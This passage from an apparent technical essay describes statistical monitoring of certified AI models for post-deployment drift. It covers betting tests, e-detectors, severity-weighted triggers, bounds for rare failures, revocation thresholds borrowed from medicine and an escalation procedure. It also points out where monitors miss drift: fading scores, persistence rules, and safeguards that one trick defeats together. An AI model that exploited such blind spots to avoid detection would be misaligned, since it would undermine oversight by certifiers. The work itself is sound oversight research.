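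where *L* is the lower end of a confidence sequence for the current loss and *U* is an upper confidence bound on the original loss. If the two bounds have error chances that add up to *δ*, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most *δ*. With a fixed ceiling such as 2%, the certifier can replace the right-hand side with the ceiling.

They tried it on a small network that reads handwritten digits, with a tolerance of 10 percentage points in the error rate. Of the distortions they applied to the images, only shifting the digit within the frame was consistently harmful, though it is arguably the one that troubles human readers least. A test for any change at all would also have flagged the harmless distortions. In another trial, on photographs with added fog, only the heaviest fog consistently set off the alarm. These are old and simple image classifiers, but the distinction between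 harmful and harmless shifts applies directly to chat models, where a new writing style in refusals is a shift that does not matter to the certificate.

The choice of bound matters a lot when failures are rare. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound that ignores how much the results vary, leaves a margin of 3.9 percentage points after 1,000 prompts, which is too wide to distinguish a 1% failure rate from a 2% one. Bounds that adapt to the variance are much tighter when nearly every result is a pass. In the researchers' simulations, they also triggered an alarm after fewer observations.

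Their method for losses that drift gradually tests the average loss since monitoring began, so it can be slow to detect a sudden rise. If a model spends 50 weeks at 1% and then jumps to 3%, the average takes another 50 weeks to reach 2%. With a limit of 2%, the model would count as within the limit for almost a year while its current loss was well over it.

### A lifetime guarantee or an average run length

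A long clean record can also delay detection in a test of current behavior. The bettor with *λ* = 0.51 loses money whenever the model behaves well, and a week with 10 failures multiplies its wealth by about 0.002. After eight such weeks it has almost nothing left. If the true failure rate then jumps to 3%, it needs 24 weeks to reach a wealth of 100, while a new bettor would need about two. *Retrain or not retrain* (2021) also notes that recovering lost capital may take a long time.

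More careful betting tests stake little while scores look normal, but they still detect changes more slowly after a long clean record. Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026), in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, measured an existing test of this kind and found its typical delay about nine times longer after 4,000 clean observations. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026), in *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales*, show that with standard betting methods the delay can grow in proportion to the length of the clean record.

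The remedy is to start a new bettor every week and add up the wealth of all of them. A bettor who starts just before the drift has no earlier losses to recover. The certifier's guarantee depends on how it funds the bettors. It can split one unit of money among them, for example by giving the bettor who starts in week *s* a share of 1/(*s*(*s* + 1)), because these shares add up to one. The bettors together then play a game that starts from one unit, so Ville's inequality still limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm. Alternatively, the certifier can give every bettor a full unit. The total then tends to grow by one unit a week even if nothing is wrong, so it will eventually reach any threshold, but it reaches a threshold of *A* on average no earlier than week *A*. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022) developed this second approach into a general method in *E-detectors* and called such a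 total an e-detector.

The next table gives the number of weeks from a jump to a 3% failure rate until the alarm, for each of these choices in the running example. It assumes 10 failures a week before the jump, 30 a week after it and a threshold of 100.

| Clean weeks before the jump | One bettor, lifetime risk 1% | New bettors sharing one unit, lifetime risk 1% | New bettors with one unit each, average run length at least 100 weeks |
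|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 52 | 146 | 6 | 3 |
| 520 | 1,434 | 8 | 3 |

Restarting removes nearly all the damage, but a lifetime guarantee still delays detection by a few extra weeks, because later bettors start with less money. Liu and colleagues prove that with any method that has a lifetime guarantee, the delay must grow at least with the logarithm of the time before the change, even if the certifier knows exactly how the model behaves before and after it.

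The two promises exclude each other, as Bhattacharyya and Ramdas explain. A rule with a finite average run length is certain to raise a false alarm eventually, so a rule that may never raise one must have an infinite average run length. The average also doesn't show how likely an early false alarm is. A rule with an average run length of about 1,000 weeks could give a provider a 50% chance of wrongly losing its certificate in the first week, if the rule otherwise waited 2,000 weeks to raise a false alarm.

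E-detectors at least rule out that extreme case. Saha and Ramdas (2026), in *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection*, give the bound: with a threshold of *A*, the chance of a false alarm by round *m* is at most *m*/*A*. At a threshold of 100 weeks, this still allows a chance of up to 52% in the first year for a model exactly at the 2% limit. (For a model at 1%, a false alarm from any of the three rules in the table is so unlikely that the certifier can ignore it.)

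A lifetime guarantee suits a legal sanction better than an average does. The certifier can tell a provider that if its model always respects the limit, the chance of ever losing the certificate through bad luck is at most 1%, however long or often anyone tests. This bound covers only one property of one model.

A certificate that expires, however, may not need a guarantee that lasts forever. If the certifier raises the e-detector's threshold from 100 to 5,200, the bound for a full year falls to 1%. In the example, the delay grows from three weeks to four, compared with six weeks under a lifetime guarantee after a clean year. The certifier gives up protection beyond the year, but the provider would have to renew the certificate then anyway.

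If an alarm only leads to a closer look, it is enough to control the average run length, which is the average time between false alarms, and the certifier can reset the total after each false alarm. *E-detectors* often use the sum over all starting points, an idea from the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure. *On Optimality Properties of the Shiryaev-Roberts Procedure* (2007) proves that if a change comes after many such resets, this procedure detects it with close to the shortest possible average delay for a given average run length.

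Zhou and colleagues use an e-detector to look for changes that nobody specified beforehand. Before each new observation, the method forms a hypothesis about what has changed and bets on it. In one version, a language model proposes questions, such as whether a restaurant review mentions the ambiance, and the method bets that the answers have changed. Each observation is compared with a small set collected before monitoring began, so the certified version doesn't have to be still running. The guarantee on the average run length is exact only in the limit of a very large comparison set, though 30 examples were enough in their trials.

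In those trials, the share of reviews that mentioned ambiance rose from 52% to 88%. The version that used questions usually found the right one and was only slightly slower than a monitor set in advance to track the true change. A monitor given a written description of the change in advance was surprisingly slow, because the description converted poorly into the numbers the monitor used to compare texts. In notes from a clinical AI scribe at the University of California, San Francisco, the changes after an update were broad, and versions that compared whole texts detected them sooner.

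Many of the rheumatologists who used the scribe said the update had improved its notes. The update still set off the alarm because the method detects any change, whether or not it is harmful. A certifier could use such a monitor to choose what to test next, and then decide on the certificate using a test with the 2% limit built into its null hypothesis.

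## Weighing how severe a failure is against how long it lasts

Every chart and test so far counts each failure equally, however severe it is. Suppose a model normally fails ten times a week, mostly with insulting jokes. If an update raises the number of jokes to 16 a week, a rule based on counts will eventually raise an alarm. If the model still fails ten times but one answer is a workable recipe for a nerve agent, the same rule will not raise one. Lowering the threshold to a single failure would catch the recipe, but a sound model would then set off the alarm almost every week.

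The certifier therefore has to grade failures as well as count them. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026) adapts four severity levels for AI agents from MIL-STD-882E, a US military safety standard. A catastrophic failure halts automated processing at once, and a critical one requires human review before anyone relies on the result. Marginal failures lead to periodic sampling, and software handles negligible ones or defers them. But the levels don't take time into account, so a marginal failure that recurs every week for a year ranks no higher than one that happens once.

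### Three designs and one record

Suppose the certifier sorts failures into minor (such as insulting jokes), serious (such as usable instructions for fraud), and grave (such as real help with a weapon that could kill many people). At certification, the model averages nine minor failures, one serious failure, and no grave failures per 1,000 prompts.

One design has separate triggers for severity and persistence. If *g* is the number of grave failures this week and *x* the total number of failures, the certifier acts when

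*g* ≥ 1, or *x* ≥ 16 in two consecutive weeks.

Google's *Alerting on SLOs*, a guide for engineers who keep online services running, pairs triggers in a similar way. Engineers get an urgent alert if errors occur at 14.4 times the service's allowed rate for an hour, and a routine ticket if they occur at the allowed rate for three days. Severity there means how many requests fail, since failed requests are much alike.

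A matrix makes the required persistence depend on the class of failure. For each class *s*, the certifier counts *d*ₛ, the number of weeks among the last four in which failures of that class exceeded their normal range, and acts when

*d*ₛ ≥ *m*ₛ.

Here the normal range is at most 14 minor failures, 3 serious ones and no grave ones. The required number of weeks, *m*ₛ, is four for minor failures, two for serious ones and one for grave ones.

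A cumulative score gives each failure a weight and lets old failures fade, much as penalty points on a driving license expire. With *a* minor, *b* serious and *g* grave failures this week, the score is

*S*(new) = 0.5 × *S*(old) + *a* + 5*b* + 20*g*,

and the certifier acts when it reaches 50. At the model's normal failure rates the score stays around 28.

The table applies all three designs to an invented record of 12 weeks.

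| Week | Minor | Serious | Grave | Total | Score | New alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 1 | 0 | 10 | 28 | |
| 2 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 9 | 27 | |
| 3 | 9 | 0 | 1 | 10 | 43 | Separate triggers, matrix |
| 4 | 10 | 1 | 0 | 11 | 36 | |
| 5 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 9 | 31 | |
| 6 | 16 | 1 | 0 | 17 | 37 | |
| 7 | 17 | 0 | 0 | 17 | 35 | Separate triggers |
| 8 | 15 | 1 | 0 | 16 | 38 | |
| 9 | 9 | 1 | 0 | 10 | 33 | |
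| 10 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 12 | 44 | |
| 11 | 9 | 2 | 0 | 11 | 41 | |
| 12 | 8 | 5 | 0 | 13 | 54 | Matrix, score |

No event raises an alarm under all three designs. The grave failure in week 3 lifts the score only to 43, so the certifier would take no action under the score-based design. The extra minor failures in weeks 6 to 8 set off only the persistence trigger, because the matrix requires a fourth week. The separate triggers miss the rise in serious failures at the end because the weekly totals stay well below 16.

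Raising the weight of a grave failure from 20 to 30 would have triggered an alarm in week 3. But in a quieter month, with a previous score of 20 and only six minor failures, the same grave failure would have brought the score to just 46. With a weighted sum, whether a nerve agent recipe triggers an alarm can depend on how many minor failures, such as insulting jokes, accompany it. Fading can also let persistent, milder failures go undetected. With a factor of 0.5, the score levels off at twice the points added each week, so a model that produced 16 minor failures and one serious one every week would level off at 42 and never trigger an alarm.

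Factories have long used such weighted sums, called demerit systems, for products with several kinds of defects. The usual chart has symmetric three-sigma limits, but Jones, Woodall and Conerly propose calculating the limits from the exact distribution of the weighted counts. The exact distribution matters for a certificate because a single grave failure adds 20 points at once, which makes the distribution far from normal. Pestana and Brilhante (2025), in *A Digital Pheromone-Based Approach for In-Control/Out-of-Control Classification*, made a score of this kind fade over time. They monitored the oil temperature of a potato chip fryer with points that decay unless later readings reinforce them, like the scent of an ant trail.

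Severity weighting also depends on assigning each incident to the right class, because changing the weights can't correct a misclassified incident. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) compared plain and severity-weighted counts of incidents with autonomous vehicles from 2014 to 2025. The plain count showed no trend, while the weighted count rose slightly (*p* = 0.078). The paper presents this as a hint that incidents may be getting worse, but the evidence is weak because 96% of the incidents were negligible or minor. The most severe class, with a weight of 50, was empty, even though fatal crashes involving Tesla's Autopilot in 2016 and an Uber test car in 2018 were well known.

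*R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), an untested proposal for evaluating AI systems continuously, assigns monitoring tiers using an ordered list of rules instead of numerical weights. The rules cover consequence, exposure and the state of the safeguards, and the first one that matches determines the tier. This makes each decision easy to explain and to dispute. For a certificate, it seems best to have a separate trigger for grave failures, so that weeks of good behavior can never offset one, and to use a matrix for everything else. A score is still useful for choosing which models to test more heavily.

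### How many bad weeks to wait for

If a weekly test has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the weeks are independent, the chance of false alarms in two given consecutive weeks is 0.05², or 0.25%. For a weekly chance *p*, the average wait until two consecutive false alarms is (1 + *p*)/*p*² weeks. At 5%, that is 420 weeks, compared with 20 for a single false alarm.

If false alarms in neighboring weeks have correlation *ρ*, the chance of two in a row is *p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance of a false alarm in any one week. When *p* is 5%, even a modest *ρ* of 0.2 raises the chance of two in a row from 0.25% to 1.2%, so the certifier sees this about every two years instead of every eight.

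Pestana and Brilhante's fryer data show how wrong such a calculation can be. They calculated that two successive averages of eight temperature readings should fall outside the three-sigma limits by chance only once in about 229 days. This happened on January 2, 2025, although production never halted that day. They attribute it to messy data, but correlation between readings could explain much of it. Readings taken 15 seconds apart had a correlation of 0.634. If that correlation fades steadily as the time between readings grows, averages of eight readings vary about 1.8 times as much as the chart assumes, and one in ten crosses a limit instead of one in 370.

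A two-of-three rule triggers when there were alarms in two of the last three weeks, even if a week without an alarm fell between them. In the running example, a sound model reaches 16 failures in 4.8% of weeks, close to the 5% above. The next table gives the average number of weeks before each rule triggers, assuming weeks are independent.

| Rule | True rate 1% | True rate 1.5% | True rate 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
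| 16 failures in one week | 21 | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| 20 failures in one week | 304 | 8.1 | 1.9 |
| 16 failures, two weeks in a row | 457 | 7.7 | 2.6 |
| 16 failures, two weeks of three | 244 | 5.7 | 2.4 |

Requiring a second bad week more than doubles the delay at 2% but cuts false alarms to about a twentieth. The two-of-three rule is a little faster than requiring two in a row but produces nearly twice as many false alarms.

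Antzoulakos and Rakitzis (2010), in *New Sensitizing Runs Rules for Shewhart type Control Charts with Applications*, compared such rules with each set to give one false alarm every 370 observations on average. To detect a shift of one standard deviation, a single-point rule takes 43.9 observations on average, a rule requiring two points in a row takes 25.8, and a rule requiring two of three takes 23.3. For a shift of four standard deviations, the single-point rule takes 1.2 and the other two take 2.04. Persistence rules therefore detect small shifts faster and large ones more slowly. The CUSUM chart detects small shifts faster still, so the main advantage of a persistence rule is that it is easy to understand.

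Waiting does the most damage when the shift is large. Google advises against alerts that require errors to last a fixed time, because a complete outage then takes as long to set off the alert as an error rate of 0.2%. With a one-hour requirement, a complete outage would use up 140% of the service's monthly error allowance before the alert went off. The timer also restarts whenever the service recovers. In Google's example, a service that fails completely for five minutes out of every ten never sets off an alert that requires ten minutes of errors. Similarly, a model that alternated between 30 failures one week and 10 the next would not trigger the two-in-a-row rule most of the time, although its average failure rate is 2%.

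The delay also depends on how far apart the tests are. *TERMon* (2026) applies a two-of-three rule to successive outputs of neural networks on small devices, where a fault may corrupt the model's stored weights. Each check wrongly flags a healthy model about 1% of the time, but the chance of a false alarm in any window of three checks is 0.03%. For the harmful fault that was hardest to detect, each check flagged the model two times in three, and the rule detected the fault within 12 outputs with at least 99% probability. Those 12 outputs may take seconds, whereas a certifier that tests weekly waits at least a week for its second result.

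### Failures too rare to find by testing

No persistence rule helps with a failure that the weekly test is unlikely to find even once. If a model fails with probability *p* on each trial, the chance of *n* clean independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. After *n* clean trials, the 95% upper bound on *p* is the largest value that would still give a clean record at least 5% of the time. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives roughly *p* = 3/*n*, because ln 0.05 is about −3.

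Ten clean trials are too few for the approximation, and by the exact formula they are consistent with a failure rate as high as 26%. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) uses this figure to criticize a rule that lets AI agents act unsupervised after ten clean approvals. Kaur (2026) calculates in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that certifying a failure rate below 1 in 100,000 takes 299,572 clean trials. At 1,000 prompts a week, that would take nearly six years.

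The real number is probably higher, because test prompts often come in families with similar wording. Kaur applies the standard correction, dividing the number of prompts by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the size of a family and *ρ* is the correlation within it. With families of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, 300,000 prompts give about as much information as 88,000 independent ones. Drug regulators use the same 3/*n* rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule can make an unobserved side effect look more common than it is, since 3/*n* is an upper bound and not an estimate.

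Users will usually encounter such a failure before the certifier does. If a model receives 1,000 harmful requests a day and fails severely on 1 in 100,000, its users will see three or four severe failures a year, while a year of weekly tests has about a 40% chance of finding one. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) offers a bound on the probability of failures unlike any seen in testing, but that bound must also be estimated from the test data.

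A certifier can learn more from each prompt by sampling many answers to it. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimated how likely each prompt was to produce a harmful answer, even when a single answer looked safe. The highest of these probabilities grew predictably with the number of prompts, so the researchers could extrapolate to larger sets. When they forecast misuse from 900 prompts to 90,000, the predicted risk was within a factor of ten of the true risk 86% of the time. That is accurate enough to set priorities but too rough to justify a revocation. The method also assumes that future prompts will resemble the tested ones, which is false for an inventive attacker's prompts.

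Another approach is to test separately the steps that lead to a grave failure. Suppose an input filter lets through 1 in 100 requests for help with weapons, the model complies with 1 in 50 of those, and an output filter misses 1 in 20 of the resulting answers. Then 1 in 100,000 requests gets a harmful answer past all three safeguards. A few thousand trials can estimate all three rates if the certifier can start each test where the previous safeguard has failed. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) uses intermediate milestones in this way to certify AI agents.

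Testing each safeguard separately and multiplying their failure rates is not enough, because the same trick may defeat all of them. Srivastava gives the range for two safeguards that fail 10% and 20% of the time. Multiplying gives a 2% chance that both fail together, but the true figure could be anywhere from 0% to 10%.

For grave properties, the certifier therefore needs triggers that don't depend on a rise in a measured rate. It can act on an incident, near misses (requests that got past some safeguards before a later one stopped them), or a safeguard that fails its own test. Srivastava's suggested defaults are to stop the system pending review after a completed grave harm and to require a fix after repeated near misses. If a safeguard fails a retest, the matter goes to a higher authority, and the system is stopped if nothing else would prevent the harm. For example, an input filter that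 starts missing one weapons request in 20 instead of one in 100 is a clear sign of a failing safeguard long before anyone obtains a recipe.

### What one event says about the model

When a user publishes a severely harmful answer from a model, the certifier has to work out whether the model has become worse or the user tried many times. At a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, someone who sends 10,000 requests has a 63% chance of getting at least one such answer, so getting one this way is not a sign of drift.

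One failure multiplies the odds that a model has drifted by roughly the ratio of the failure rate with drift to the rate without it. Kaur compares this with the evidence from a test of 520 prompts that finds no failures, assuming throughout that drift doubles the failure rate. If the rate with drift is 1 in 100,000, one failure about doubles the odds of drift, while the clean test lowers them by only 0.3%. If the rate with drift is 1%, the clean test is the stronger evidence. A single failure therefore deserves much more attention where failures should almost never happen.

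The certifier can first replay the exact conversation several hundred times, as Jones and colleagues did with their prompts. A grave answer that recurs in 40% of replays can't be a fluke, but one that appears once in 500 replays might be. Other testers can then reword the request to see whether the weakness extends beyond the original wording. The certifier should also replay the attack on the certified version, if that version still runs. By Kaur's reasoning, a success barely changes the odds of drift if the attack works on 90% of attempts against a drifted model and 85% against a sound one. If those rates are 90% and 10%, one success raises the odds ninefold.

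If an attack works equally well on the certified and deployed versions of a model, the model hasn't drifted, but the certifier may have been wrong to issue the certificate. Whether the certificate should stand depends on the property it certifies. A certificate that limits failures in ordinary use can remain valid even if an expert makes the model fail after 10,000 attempts. A certificate of resistance to determined misuse covers that kind of effort. The certifier then has to consider how much effort others would now need, which may be none once someone has published a working attack.

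### How certain the certifier must be

Let *P* be the probability that the model has drifted unacceptably, *C*(false) the cost of revoking a sound model's certificate, and *C*(missed) the cost of leaving a drifted model certified. Revoking has an expected cost of (1 − *P*) × *C*(false), and not revoking has an expected cost of *P* × *C*(missed). Revoking is cheaper when

*P* > *C*(false) / (*C*(false) + *C*(missed)).

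Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer derived the same formula for doctors who must decide whether to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. In *The threshold model revisited*, Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018) write it as 1/(1 + *B*/*H*), where *B* is the benefit of treating a sick patient and *H* is the harm of treating a healthy one.

Suppose a wrongful revocation costs $10 million. If missed drift toward insulting jokes also costs $10 million, the certifier should revoke when *P* exceeds 50%. If missed drift toward helping with weapons costs $990 million, the threshold falls to 1%. The 17 failures in week 9 put the chance that the model had reached 2% at about 25%, which is below the threshold for jokes but far above the one for weapons.

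Doctors similarly may treat malaria on a weak suspicion because it kills quickly, but want near certainty before giving chemotherapy (*Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*). In *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB*, de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues (2023) review a study that asked clinicians about hypothetical patients with HIV and possible tuberculosis. Clinicians would start treatment at a probability of 75% to 80% for stable patients who might have tuberculosis in the lungs, but at close to zero for unstable patients with possible tuberculous meningitis.

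Taken literally, though, the formula would have required the certifier to revoke the certificate for the weapons property before seeing any failures. The certifier put the chance of drift at one in twenty before week 9, which already exceeded that property's 1% threshold. The sensible reading is that nobody should issue a certificate for such a property until the evidence has brought *P* well below the threshold. Kaur estimates that if a missed failure is 100 times as bad as a delay and the starting odds are even, ruling out a failure rate of 1% in favor of half that rate takes 915 clean prompts, and ruling out 1 in 10,000 takes 92,097.

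People also disagree about how bad each kind of error is, and doctors' treatment thresholds suggest how much they can disagree. When a sputum smear does not confirm tuberculosis, calculations favor treatment once the probability of disease reaches 2% to 3%, but de Rooij and colleagues report that most physicians would not treat below 20% to 50%. One explanation is that doctors count a death they cause as worse than one they fail to prevent. In one of the studies, including cost and regret raised the calculated threshold from 2.8% to 11.9%. A certifier's staff may similarly count destroying a working business as worse than failing to prevent harm.

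Djulbegovic and colleagues also warn against double counting. If the certifier defines unacceptable drift by the harm it causes, that harm counts toward both *P* and *C*(missed). Defining drift as a failure rate above 2% avoids this.

Rare disasters make the formula even less stable. Suppose missed drift usually costs $1 million but has a 1% chance of costing $10 billion. The average cost is then about $101 million, and if a false revocation costs $10 million, the threshold is 9%. The threshold rises to 48% if the chance of disaster is 0.1% and falls to 1% if it is 10%. Nobody can estimate such a chance to within a factor of ten. Srivastava therefore requires a separate severe scenario for each high-consequence harm, even when the expected loss is low. The formula is most useful for showing which assumptions a proposed threshold depends on.

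Suspension gives the certifier a third option besides revoking and doing nothing, so the single threshold becomes two. Suppose a wrongful revocation costs $10 million and missed drift costs $30 million, which puts the single threshold at 25%. A suspension costs $2 million, stops the harm and leads to the right decision. Suspending is then cheaper than doing nothing once the probability of drift, *P*, exceeds 2/30, or about 7%, and revoking is cheaper than suspending only above 80%. De Rooij and colleagues describe the same change when doctors can order a test. For a stable hospital patient, the single threshold of about 80% is replaced by one of 8% for testing and one of 97% for treating immediately.

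If suspension does little harm, using it as an intermediate step lets the certifier act earlier and demand more evidence before revoking. But if the certifier suspends models at a 7% probability of drift, about 13 out of 14 suspensions would affect models that had not drifted. If customers left for good after a suspension, it would do nearly as much harm as a revocation, and suspension would make sense over a narrower range of probabilities.

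### Automatic action or a judgment by people

The main argument for automatic action after a grave failure is speed. Google notes that a service with a monthly availability target of 99.999% uses up its entire downtime allowance in 26 seconds of complete outage, before any engineer could respond. A published attack on a chat model spreads more slowly, but waiting for a committee to meet may still take too long. An automatic rule also helps guard against pressure to be lenient, and the doctors' thresholds suggest that people relying on intuition may wait for far more certainty than the consequences justify.

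The argument for human judgment is that a single event is easy to misread. Suppose the grader wrongly marks 1 in 10,000 harmless answers as grave. With 1,000 answers a week, a rule that suspended certificates on the grader's mark alone would suspend a sound model about five times a year. Software also can't easily tell a recipe that works from one that only looks plausible, or an old weakness from a new one.

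Published guidance is divided on how far to automate the response to a severe failure. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* recommends halting processing immediately for the worst failures and sending those one level down to people. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) combines automated alerts with structured human review for the most severe failures. Srivastava's proposal uses the register of evidence to flag that a decision is necessary, but not to make it. None of the three has evidence from certificates on which arrangement works best.

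The disagreement is smaller if the automatic step is temporary. A person can read a flagged answer within an hour, which removes most of the grader's errors. If the reader confirms that the answer is a severe failure, the rule can trigger an immediate suspension of the affected use for a few days while specialists replay the conversation and examine the safeguards. People should decide whether to revoke the certificate, since revocation is hard to undo and depends on facts that no trigger measures. The rule also has to specify what happens if the specialists miss their deadline. If the suspension lapses, a provider gains by delaying the investigation. If it continues indefinitely, the certifier has in effect revoked the certificate without deciding to.

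## From an alarm to suspension, revocation and reinstatement

Suppose a certifier has certified 200 models for 12 properties each and tests each property weekly with 1,000 prompts, which makes 2,400 tests a week. The reference failure rate is 1% and the limit is 2%. If 20 or more failures trigger an alarm, a property still at 1% has a 0.33% chance of triggering one in each test. If every property is still at 1%, that means about eight false alarms a week. A model that stays at 1% on all 12 properties has an 87% chance of at least one alarm within a year. If a single alarm were enough for revocation, hardly any certificates would last two years.

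### How many alarms are real

The share of alarms that come from real drift depends on how common drift is, which nobody knows for certified models. If 1 in 100 of the 2,400 properties has drifted to the 2% limit, those 24 properties set off about 13 alarms a week and the other properties about eight, so 62% of alarms are real. If only 1 in 1,000 has drifted, real alarms fall to little more than one a week while false alarms stay at about eight, so only 14% are real.

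The certifier can require more failures before an alarm, at a price in missed drift.

| Failures needed | False alarms a week | Real share, 1 in 100 drifted | Real share, 1 in 1,000 drifted | Weekly chance of an alarm at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 7.9 | 62% | 14% | 53% |
| 22 | 1.6 | 85% | 35% | 36% |
| 26 | 0.04 | 99% | 88% | 11% |

The last row comes from an error budget, which fixes the total risk of false alarms and divides it among the tests. If the certifier accepts a 5% chance of any false alarm in a week, each of the 2,400 tests is allowed a chance of about 0.002%, so an alarm requires 26 failures. Nearly all alarms are then real, but a model at the limit goes unnoticed for nine weeks on average. The certifier could instead assign half the budget to the weapons property and detect drift there sooner.

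An error budget adds much less delay in a betting test, where evidence accumulates. To keep a provider's lifetime risk of wrongful revocation at 1% across all 12 properties, the certifier gives each property a twelfth of that 1%, which raises the required wealth from 100 to 1,200. At a true rate of 3%, the delay grows from about two weeks to about three.

False-discovery control limits the share of alarms that are false, rather than the chance of any false alarm. The usual procedure ranks the *m* tests by p-value (the chance of a result at least that extreme if nothing is wrong), starting with the smallest. It finds the largest *k* for which the *k*th p-value is at most *kq*/*m*, where *q* is the tolerated share of false alarms, and flags the first *k* tests. With *q* at 10%, a test flagged alone must have a p-value of at most 0.004%, but if 20 tests are flagged, their p-values can be as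 high as 0.08%.

*Statistical methods for healthcare regulation* (Spiegelhalter, Sherlaw-Johnson and colleagues, 2012) describes how England's hospital regulator faced this problem with around 200,000 possible charts of patient deaths. The procedure's threshold changed with the data, which made it hard to justify to a general audience. With *q* at 10%, the threshold was usually near a p-value of 0.001, so the regulator fixed it there. In the running example, that means 22 failures. A provider could also object to a moving threshold because an alarm about its model would depend partly on how badly other companies' models did that week.

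A confirmation test collects new evidence about the model, which no adjustment of thresholds can do. The certifier sends 4,000 fresh prompts and excludes the batch that caused the alarm, because that batch was selected for its high failure count. With a 2.5% chance of error in each direction, the certifier concludes that the failure rate is below 2% if there are 62 failures or fewer, and above 2% if there are 99 or more. A model with a true failure rate of 1% passes 99.96% of the time. Of the eight false alarms a week, only about one every five or six years would remain after confirmation, and the extra prompts would increase the certifier's testing by less than 4%.

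A confirmation test on fresh prompts rules out bad luck as the cause of an alarm, but little else. If the grader has become harsher, the model will seem to fail this test too.

### The doctors whose patients died too often

The best evidence on what causes alarms, once chance has been ruled out, comes from British family medicine. Harold Shipman, a family doctor, killed more than 200 of his patients, most of them elderly, between 1975 and 1998. He was caught because he forged a will badly. The public inquiry that followed examined whether statistics could have exposed him sooner.

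For that inquiry, Aylin, Best and colleagues (2003), in *Following Shipman*, drew CUSUM charts of deaths among the patients of 1,009 family doctors from 1993 to 1999. They set the thresholds to allow for the number of doctors and for unmeasured differences between patients. Charts designed to detect a rise of two standard deviations flagged 33 doctors, including Shipman. Charts designed to detect a rise of four flagged 12, again including Shipman. Spiegelhalter and Best (2004), in *Shipman's statistical legacy*, report that the other 11 had many patients who died in care homes, which probably explained their death rates. An alarm on the stricter charts therefore raised the chance that a doctor was a murderer from about 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 12, which is impressive for a screening test, although the other 11 doctors were probably innocent.

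*An investigation into GPs with high patient mortality rates* (Billett, Kendall and Old, 2005) examined five of the 11 GPs. After adjustment for age and sex, their patients' death rates were 45% to 139% above the county average. Two experienced doctors read the notes of 153 patients who had died and found no evidence of poor care. The death rates correlated strongly with the share of deaths that occurred in nursing homes (0.95, though from only five doctors). For one of the five, just 10% of deaths were in nursing homes, but a further 54% were in residential homes.

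The investigation was slow and expensive, and for 39 patients the notes were too thin for either reviewer to say whether they would have signed the death certificate. Billett and colleagues also point out that a high number of deaths in nursing homes does not show that the care there was good. Similarly, when a model fails more often because users have begun to ask harder questions, the cause is innocent but people still receive the harmful answers.

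*Risk-adjusted sequential probability ratio tests* (Spiegelhalter, Grigg and colleagues, 2003) found that the charts would have raised an alarm about Shipman in either 1985 or 1997, depending on the data source and on whom he was compared with. Even the earlier alarm would have come after about 64 killings, and nobody was collecting the necessary data at the time. Evidence to the Thirlwall Inquiry, the later public inquiry into the deaths of babies at an English hospital, puts the alarm about 18 months before anyone raised concerns about Shipman.

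In 2007 the hospital regulator began following up mortality alarms routinely. Its analysts check the data, ask the hospital for an explanation and put the reply before a panel. In the first year it pursued 42 of 85 alarms. *National hospital mortality surveillance system* (Cecil, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2018) examined 154 later cases that the regulator had pursued. Hospitals found care they could improve in 69% of these and thought that failings might have affected patients in 25%. Half the cases involved errors in how the hospital coded its records. The 69% probably overstates how many alarms were real, because the hospitals investigated themselves and nobody reviewed comparable notes where there had been no alarm.

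Mid Staffordshire, a hospital trust, also kept blaming coding for a series of alarms that began in mid-2007. The regulator opened an investigation in March 2008 and found sustained excess mortality. Given Cecil and colleagues' figures, the excuse was plausible and the regulator was right to consider it, but the regulator needed a quick way to check it. If a provider blames the grader for an alarm, a certifier can test that claim in an afternoon by regrading stored answers.

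A certifier also has to act much faster. In Cecil and colleagues' data, the median time from the alarm to the letter was 15 weeks, and closing the case took another 23. If a model receives 1,000 harmful requests a day and its failure rate has risen from 1% to 3%, it gives 2,100 extra harmful answers in 15 weeks.

### Eight steps

A certifier could model its steps from an alarm to a sanction on the hospital procedure. The counts and time limits below are untested proposals for the running example.

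| Step | Evidence needed | Who decides | Time limit | What the provider may contest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 20 failures in a week, or a CUSUM over its threshold | Software, by a published rule | Same day | Nothing yet |
| Notice | An alarm from a batch that ran correctly | Analyst on duty | 1 day | Errors of fact, such as the wrong model version |
| Confirmation test | 4,000 fresh prompts, spread over several days | Published rule; 62 failures or fewer close the case | 5 days | Individual grades |
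| Diagnosis | Regraded answers, an identity test, the provider's record of changes | Certifier's specialists | 10 days | The cause |
| Repair period | 99 failures or more, a cause the provider can remove, no grave harm | Certification manager | 14 days, once | The length and the remedy |
| Restriction | A proven breach confined to one use, or a late repair | Certification manager | Review every 14 days | The scope |
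| Suspension | 99 failures or more in a new test after the repair period, or a confirmed grave failure | Panel that took no part in the testing | 90 days | All the evidence, at a hearing within a week |
| Revocation | A betting test begun after the last repair reaches 1,200, or the suspension ends without a repair | The same panel plus an outside member | 30 days to decide | Everything, before an outside appeal body |

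Most cases should end before suspension. Suppose a model fails 23 times in one week and then 108 times in the 4,000-prompt test. The identity test shows no change to the model, and the stored answers get the same grades as before. However, the provider's records show that someone shortened the system prompt. The provider restores the old prompt within the repair period, a new test finds 41 failures, and no customer loses anything.

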